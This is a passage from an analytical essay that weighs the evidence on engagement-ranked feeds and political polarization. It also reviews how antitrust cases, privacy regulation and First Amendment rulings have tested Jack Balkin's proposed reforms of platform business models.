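The same 2020 experiment became the standard evidence that feeds matter less than critics think. People with chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of posts, but Guess and colleagues detected no change in their political attitudes or in their dislike of people in the opposing party (affective polarization). Later experiments on X did find effects, though not all of the same kind.

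Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) left the ranked feed in place and moved only certain posts. Their paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, appeared in *Science* in 2025. A language model checked political posts for eight features, including partisan hostility and support for undemocratic practices, and marked any post with at least four. Such posts made up about a tenth of participants' feeds. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 people completed one of two parallel experiments, each with its own control group, that changed the feed for seven days.

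When an extension pushed the marked posts down, participants saw 91 percent fewer of them, and their feelings toward the other party warmed by 2.11 degrees on a 0-to-100 scale. When it added such posts, feelings cooled by 2.48 degrees. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change with about three years of the long-term trend in American polarization. But the estimates are imprecise, and the warming could plausibly be as small as 0.15 degrees. The changes in anger and sadness that people reported while scrolling had also disappeared by the final survey.

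Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the algorithm as X ran it. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 paid American users to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. About a quarter had already been using the chronological feed, so the experiment could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

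Switching the algorithm on raised engagement and moved opinions to the right. People who switched it on were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, favourably. Switching it off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because the algorithm leads people to follow conservative activists, whom they keep following after they return to a chronological feed. That would help explain the null result of the 2020 Meta experiment, which only switched algorithms off.

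It does not explain why turning X's algorithm on or off had no significant effect on affective polarization, which Piccardi's team did change. Piccardi's team targeted hostile posts, while switching between whole feeds changes hostility, news, entertainment and the number of strangers all at once, and some of those effects may cancel out. Timing may matter too, because Piccardi's participants answered the final survey after one week of treatment and might have adjusted after seven weeks.

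A much larger experiment suggests that the effect on polarization can last but is very small. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives for up to six months around the 2024 election. Some alternatives promoted compassionate or reasoned posts, and another added news from reliable sources with varied politics. On average, the five alternatives reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations, including a 1.5-degree drop in the gap between people's feelings toward the two parties. Gauthier's team could easily have missed an effect that small among the roughly 1,200 people who started on the chronological feed.

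Most of the other outcomes did not improve. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being or support for partisan violence, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Even adding reliable news did not increase participants' knowledge of the news, which is disappointing given Balkin's concern with public knowledge. The researchers expect larger effects if a platform changed everyone's feed, since politicians and journalists might then write differently, but an experiment that changes the feeds of only scattered individuals cannot test this.

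People can also disagree about which of these effects count as harm. A shift toward conservative opinions does not in itself damage the public sphere, and many people who hold those opinions would call it an improvement. The finding that X's algorithm demoted posts by traditional news organisations is more relevant to Balkin's argument, because he thinks a healthy public sphere depends on institutions with professional norms.

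### Would a different business model reduce the harm?

Researchers could test this claim directly only by randomly assigning whole platforms to different sources of income and comparing what each one promoted. None of these experiments does that, and it is hard to see how one could. A business model applies to a whole company rather than to individual users, and there are few large companies to assign.

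The closest evidence comes from an experiment in which Facebook kept ads out of the feeds of a random group of users for years. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) compared this group with ordinary users in a sample of 53,083. They offered people real money to give up Facebook to measure how much each group valued it, and found no significant difference. In a 2024 version of the paper, the median user wanted $31.95 a month to give it up, and the study was large enough to detect a difference of $3.18. Four of the seven authors worked at Meta.

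This result is little evidence for or against Balkin's claim, because the experiment removed the advertisements without changing how Facebook made its money. The company still earned its income from everyone else's attention, so it had no new reason to rank posts differently for anyone. The study also measured only direct effects on consumers, as Collis acknowledges in slides about it. It recorded what Facebook was worth to the person using it and left out harm to others. The experiment does show that advertisements themselves bother people less than one might expect, but Balkin's complaint is a different one.

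Stray's experiment gives some indirect evidence against a simple version of Balkin's diagnosis. The alternative feeds reduced time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2, but increased time on X by 0.32. Piccardi's team found no significant change in engagement when they moved hostile posts, and those posts drew no more engagement than moderate political ones. If X could run a less hostile feed without losing its audience, advertising income does not fully explain its current feed. Habit, poor measurement or the owner's preferences could also be responsible. The findings also offer some support for Balkin's proposed reforms, since they suggest that companies could afford better rules.

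Another challenge comes from *Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025), which simulated a social network with language models as users. Problems like those of real platforms appeared even without engagement ranking. If people behave the same way, changing how companies earn money might leave many of these problems in place.

A simulation can show that a cause is unnecessary in the simulated world, but not how much it contributes in the real one, where a company with revenue targets keeps adjusting the feed. The simulated users may also reproduce habits from existing platforms, because language models learned from text that people wrote online, some of it under engagement ranking. Balkin never claimed that the business model was the only cause, so the simulation is a stronger objection to the view that a new algorithm would be enough than to his argument.

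Researchers are starting to check such models against human behaviour. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), by a team that included a researcher at Meta, tested three ways of getting 13,835 artificial users to engage with verified news. Adding news to feeds had effects in the same direction as in a comparable study with human participants. This is encouraging for predicting clicks over a short period, but it does not validate a model of how a whole network becomes polarized.

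### Which claims rest on evidence

There is good experimental evidence from Facebook that hostile content earns attention, and good evidence from Twitter that engagement ranking promotes hostile political content. There is also reasonable evidence that changing a feed can change political attitudes, though the effects on polarization are small and depend on what the researchers changed. Extending these claims from hostile content to false content is mostly inference, and the 2020 results on untrustworthy content are evidence against part of it. The claim that a different business model would reduce the harm is also inference.

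The evidence also comes from different platforms. Hiding toxic posts clearly reduced attention and advertising views on Facebook, but switching off Facebook's algorithm did not change users' attitudes. On X, the feed did change attitudes, but the evidence that hostility holds people's attention there is weak, and Stray's results suggest the opposite. There is not yet strong evidence from any one platform for every step from advertising income to public harm.

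## What happened when laws and business models changed

Courts and regulators have tried versions of several of Balkin's reforms. American judges have tested the competition reforms most fully, and have so far refused to break up either of the companies his argument focuses on.

### The attempt to break up Meta

In December 2020 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal competition and consumer protection law, sued Meta, then called Facebook. The agency alleged that the company had kept an illegal monopoly by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. The Associated Press (2026) reported that an FTC win could have forced Meta to sell both.

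On 18 November 2025, after a six-week trial without a jury, Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta in the FTC's antitrust case. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell explains that the FTC had to prove that Meta currently held a monopoly, and that showing it held one when it bought Instagram and WhatsApp was not enough.

The result depended on how Judge Boasberg defined the market. The FTC said that Meta dominated "personal social networking", meaning apps for keeping up with friends and family. Rosner and Jacobson report in *FTC Loses Challenge to Meta's Instagram and WhatsApp Deals* (2025) that the agency failed to prove this was a separate market from social media in general. If people spent 60 million hours a day on Meta's apps, 10 million on a small rival in the narrow market, and 130 million on TikTok and YouTube, Meta would have 86 percent of the narrow market but only 30 percent of the wide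 one. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Wins FTC Antitrust Trial Over Instagram, WhatsApp Deals* (2025) quotes Boasberg as writing that the FTC had "understandably struggled to fix the boundaries of Meta's product market".

Kellogg Hansen (2025), a law firm that represented Meta, says that the judge relied on field experiments, platform outages and India's ban on TikTok. If people switch to TikTok when Facebook goes down, the two apps compete for their time.

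Balkin doubted that existing antitrust law could do what he wanted, and the ruling supports that doubt. It also supports his wish to stop large companies from buying start-ups, because thirteen years passed between the Instagram purchase and the judgment, and by then the market had changed.

The evidence on switching fits Balkin's argument less well, because he claims that unhappy users cannot effectively leave. It shows that the apps compete for time, but not that users can punish a company for promoting rumours. People who open TikTok during a Facebook outage have not taken their friends with them, and Facebook's moderation is not why they switched.

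Competition also seems to have changed the feed in a way Balkin did not want. MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026) reports that Meta told the appeals court that friends' posts now make up less than 15 percent of posts in Facebook's feed and 5 percent in Instagram's. Those figures help Meta's case because they make its apps look more like TikTok. If they are right, rivalry with TikTok probably changed what Facebook's users see more than any law discussed here did. It also made the services more alike, when Balkin had hoped competition would make them more varied. He could answer that he did not have in mind competition among a few giants that all sell advertising, and we can't tell from this case whether a dozen smaller companies would have behaved differently.

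The FTC filed its notice of appeal in the Meta monopoly case on 20 January 2026 (AFP, *US regulator appeals Meta's court victory in monopoly case*, 2026). In October it was still asking the appeals court to revive the case (MediaPost, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*, 2026).

### Google and the separation of advertising functions

Balkin also wants to separate brokering advertisements from running a platform. The closest test is the government's case against Google over its advertising technology, although it concerns advertisements on other companies' websites more than those in social feeds. When someone opens a newspaper's web page, software called an ad server offers the advertising space for sale, and an exchange auctions it among advertisers while the page loads. Google owns a leading ad server, DFP, and a leading exchange, AdX.

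The Justice Department and several states sued Google in January 2023. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for both tools and had tied one to the other. Google's lawyers had argued that the government ignored competition from social media, streaming services and Amazon, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The anti-trust tides have turned* (2025). Meta won its own case with a similar argument seven months after the Google ruling.

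The department then asked the court to make Google sell AdX, publish the code that decides DFP's auctions and, if necessary, sell the rest of DFP. Brinkema rejected all three requests on 2 September 2026 (PPC Land, 2026). In an opinion unsealed two weeks later, she called a sale "neither realistic nor needed", according to TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*. She thought changes caused by AI might overtake a long effort to dismantle the business.

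She ordered Google to make its tools work with rivals' tools. The Department of Justice (2026) says that AdX must now send live bids to competing ad servers and that Google may not favour itself in bidding. Suppose a newspaper earns $100,000 a month from advertisers who bid through AdX. If it could receive those bids properly only through DFP, switching to another ad server would put much of that income at risk. Under the order, it could switch and still receive the bids.

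The ruling relies on interoperability instead of separation, which the government had warned against. In a brief filed before the ruling, the Department of Justice argued that rules on conduct alone would require Google "to act contrary to its economic incentives" under permanent supervision. Balkin raises a similar objection to asking platforms to behave better while leaving their incentives in place. Opening the exchange to rivals may weaken Google's incentives over time, but Google still owns both tools.

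The order may not last. The Justice Department has not ruled out appealing the decision to reject a breakup, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*. Publishers suing Google in New York have argued that Google's own appeal should not delay their trial, according to Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that three out of three federal attempts to break up large technology companies have failed.

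Macpherson (2026), in *The Google Ad Tech Remedies Matter to You, Too*, argues that Google's dominance has fuelled disinformation and reduced the diversity of viewpoints online, and she expects both to continue under the order. The link to journalism is plausible, because a newspaper that keeps more of each advertising dollar can pay for more reporting. The link to disinformation is weaker, because a website that publishes invented rumours can sell space through similar auctions and would also benefit from cheaper brokerage. The size of the business also limits what a breakup could have done for social media. TechSpot puts Google's whole advertising technology business at $30 billion in revenue last year, about 8 percent of the total for its parent company, Alphabet.

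### Utah's experiment with interoperability

Utah's Digital Choice Act, passed in 2025, requires the kind of interoperability that Balkin wants. Social media companies must let users move their data, including their connections and posts, to another service, and must provide open technical interfaces through which services can share that data at the user's request. The legislature set the law to take effect on 1 July 2026, so even full compliance from that day would have given only five months of experience by December.

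Letting users move their connections to a new service raises the problem that Cambridge Analytica exposed, because a list of someone's friends is also information about those friends. The transfer must include enough detail to identify them at the new service to be useful, and a careful transfer would also need their permission. Utah also required interoperability without the fiduciary duties that Balkin would attach to it.

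A single state is also a poor place to test the remedy, because social networks cross state lines. Someone in Salt Lake City may have most of her friends in Idaho or California, where companies need not offer the same rights. If few people switched platforms, critics might blame the remedy rather than its limited reach.

The European Union's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest technology companies, imposes a narrower requirement that WhatsApp exchange messages with rival services that ask to connect. In November 2025 Meta announced the first two partners, BirdyChat and Haiket, both small companies. Their users can write to friends on WhatsApp without joining it, which is the benefit Balkin wants. But the rule covers messaging and not public feeds, so it provides no evidence on whether connected networks would choose different ways to rank and moderate posts.

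### Paying or accepting tracking in Europe

Meta's European subscription is a more direct test of a change in business model. From November 2023, Facebook and Instagram users in the European Union had to either agree to let Meta combine their data for personalised advertising or pay for a version without advertisements. The subscription at first cost €9.99 a month on the web and €12.99 on phones. In November 2024 Meta cut the web price to €5.99 and added a second free option, in which advertisements were less personalised but users could not skip some of them.

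In April 2025 the European Commission, which enforces the Digital Markets Act, fined Meta €200 million for making users choose between accepting tracking and paying for a subscription. It found that Meta should have offered people who refused tracking an equivalent service that used less of their data. The fine covered the months before Meta added another free option. In December 2025 the Commission announced that, from January 2026, Meta would give users a clearer choice between sharing all their data for fully personalised advertisements and sharing less data for advertisements with more limited personalisation.

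The Commission did not say how many people subscribed when it announced the fine. The Commission's objection did not depend on that number, because a user who cannot afford the fee has little choice even if many others pay. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, likened the decision to a multibillion-dollar tariff. He had reason to exaggerate, but his complaint suggests that Meta expected limits on data to be expensive.

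These changes did not require Meta to rank posts differently. The subscription removed advertisements and stopped Meta from using subscribers' data for advertising, but Meta did not promise them a feed that favoured accurate posts. Less personalised advertisements may earn Meta less for each second of attention, but Meta still earns more if it shows lurid rumours that keep people looking longer.

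The European Union regulates feeds through the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to offer at least one feed that is not based on profiling the user. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to respect users' choice of feed, after the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom complained that Meta's apps kept returning people to the profiled feed. The European Union has not relied on new business models to improve feeds, and its experience so far does not confirm that they would.

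After Musk's takeover, X began selling subscriptions that made the buyer's replies more prominent. In October 2024 it announced that it would pay popular users based on how much paying subscribers engaged with their posts, instead of on the advertisements shown in replies. The money now came from subscriptions, but users could still earn more by writing infuriating posts. This fits Balkin's warning that subscriptions will not fix the externality by themselves, though a different subscription service could reward something other than engagement.

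### Whether any law requires loyalty

Balkin's central privacy reform has had no comparable test. The Data Care Act, which Senator Brian Schatz introduced in 2018, would have placed Balkin's three proposed duties on online services, but Congress did not pass it. At the end of 2025, no American statute imposed a general duty of loyalty on platforms toward all their users.

Some states have come closer to Balkin's fiduciary model in laws about children. Under Maryland's Kids Code of 2024, companies should consider children's best interests. The law defines those interests partly by whether a company benefits at a child's expense, which resembles a duty of loyalty. A Vermont law passed in 2025 will impose a minimum duty of care toward minors from January 2027. It covers harms such as emotional distress and compulsive use, but a company could avoid those harms and still use what it knows about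 a teenager to sell her things she does not need.

The dispute between Balkin and his critics over whether fiduciary duties would change much remains open. Resolving it would take a statute that imposes those duties on platforms toward adult users, and a court ruling on whether a particular advertisement breached them.

### Whether the First Amendment protects the business model

Balkin fears that courts might strike down such a statute. In his 2023 article, he argues that when digital companies' interests conflict with those of their users, First Amendment rights will probably benefit the companies most. He expects reformers on the left and right to respond with "de-constitutionalization", legal theories that turn disputes about online speech into ordinary questions of statute and administration. His model is the New Deal, after which courts largely stopped using the Constitution to block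 economic regulation. He expects only a partial change this time, and notes that state laws could still fail on other constitutional grounds, such as limits on state interference with interstate commerce.

*Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) shows why Balkin worries. Data companies bought pharmacy records showing which doctors prescribed which drugs. They sold reports based on these records to drug manufacturers, whose salespeople used them to decide which doctors to visit and what to tell them. Vermont required a doctor's consent before pharmacies could sell the records for marketing or manufacturers could use them for it, but left the records available for purposes such as research. The Supreme Court struck down the law 6–3. The majority reasoned that Vermont had singled out marketing as a kind of speech and drug manufacturers as speakers, and had not justified doing so. Justice Stephen Breyer,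 dissenting, considered the law an ordinary regulation of commerce.

A law that let platforms use browsing records for research but not for advertising would look much like Vermont's. The majority suggested that a broader privacy law, allowing disclosure in only a few narrow circumstances, would be a different case. A rule aimed only at targeted advertising may therefore be more vulnerable than a general duty about how companies treat personal data. This gives Balkin a legal reason to prefer fiduciary duties, though a judge might still object if the duty of loyalty restricted only persuasive messages.

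*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) is harder to judge against Balkin's predictions. Florida and Texas had passed laws limiting how large platforms could remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined all the laws' possible uses. But the majority explained that a company compiling a feed under its own content standards is engaging in expression, and that Texas could not interfere merely to improve the balance of opinions. The decision gave companies protection but gave users no right to keep their posts up, which matches Balkin's prediction about who would benefit. Yet he thinks platforms should have editorial rights, so the decision is not an example of the outcome he fears most.

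The majority did not decide how to treat a feed that responds only to users' behaviour and not to the company's own content standards. This question bears directly on engagement ranking. If such a feed is not expression, government may have more room to regulate software that promotes a lurid rumour than a moderator's decision to remove it.

California's 2024 law on addictive feeds bars companies from giving minors feeds that recommend posts using data about the user, unless a parent consents. The law restricts how companies use data, whatever opinions the posts express, much as Balkin's approach would. In September 2025 a federal appeals court refused to block the feed restrictions in a challenge by NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies. The judges thought some personalised feeds might be expressive and others not, depending on how each company's algorithm worked, so NetChoice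 could not settle the matter for all its members at once. However, they blocked a rule that would have hidden the number of likes from minors by default.

That is only a procedural setback for the companies. Meta, Google and TikTok brought their own suits in November 2025, and each could give the court details of its algorithm that NetChoice had not supplied. A company that wants protection may also have an incentive to describe its ranking as editorial judgement, even if it tells advertisers that the same system simply shows people what they like.

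Another decision is evidence against Balkin's fear that the platforms' business model can't be regulated. In *TikTok v. Garland* (January 2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market, even though some 170 million American users stood to lose a place to speak. The Court accepted the government's interest in keeping China from collecting data about those users. The ruling may not help ordinary privacy laws much, because judges tend to defer to the government on national security.

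The evidence is also mixed for the other half of Balkin's prediction, that protection for individuals would weaken. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Court made threats harder to punish by requiring proof that the speaker at least recklessly disregarded how threatening the words would seem. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), it upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check visitors' ages, although the checks also burden adults. These decisions do not yet amount to the "worst of all possible worlds" that he fears.

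### Why the effect on public debate is hard to measure

Several things changed for Meta's European users at about the same time. They got the new subscription and advertising options and feeds without profiling, and in October 2025 Meta stopped selling political advertisements in the European Union because of new transparency rules. If Europeans had become better informed in 2026, researchers could not have attributed this to the advertising settlement without ruling out the other changes, as well as elections and wars.

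In these cases, Boasberg examined where people spend their time, Brinkema examined how auctions work, and the Commission examined whether users had a real choice about their data. None of them needed to measure how many posts in a feed were false or whether readers had learned anything from it.

Researchers could run a better test if a platform limited tracking in ten countries one year and in ten others the next. They could compare how often its feeds promoted untrustworthy posts in the two groups, but they would need ranking data that companies seldom share. Even with that data, they would learn mostly about effects that appear quickly. Balkin expects it to take many years to rebuild the professional institutions that produce knowledge, and a comparison lasting one or two years could easily miss that change.
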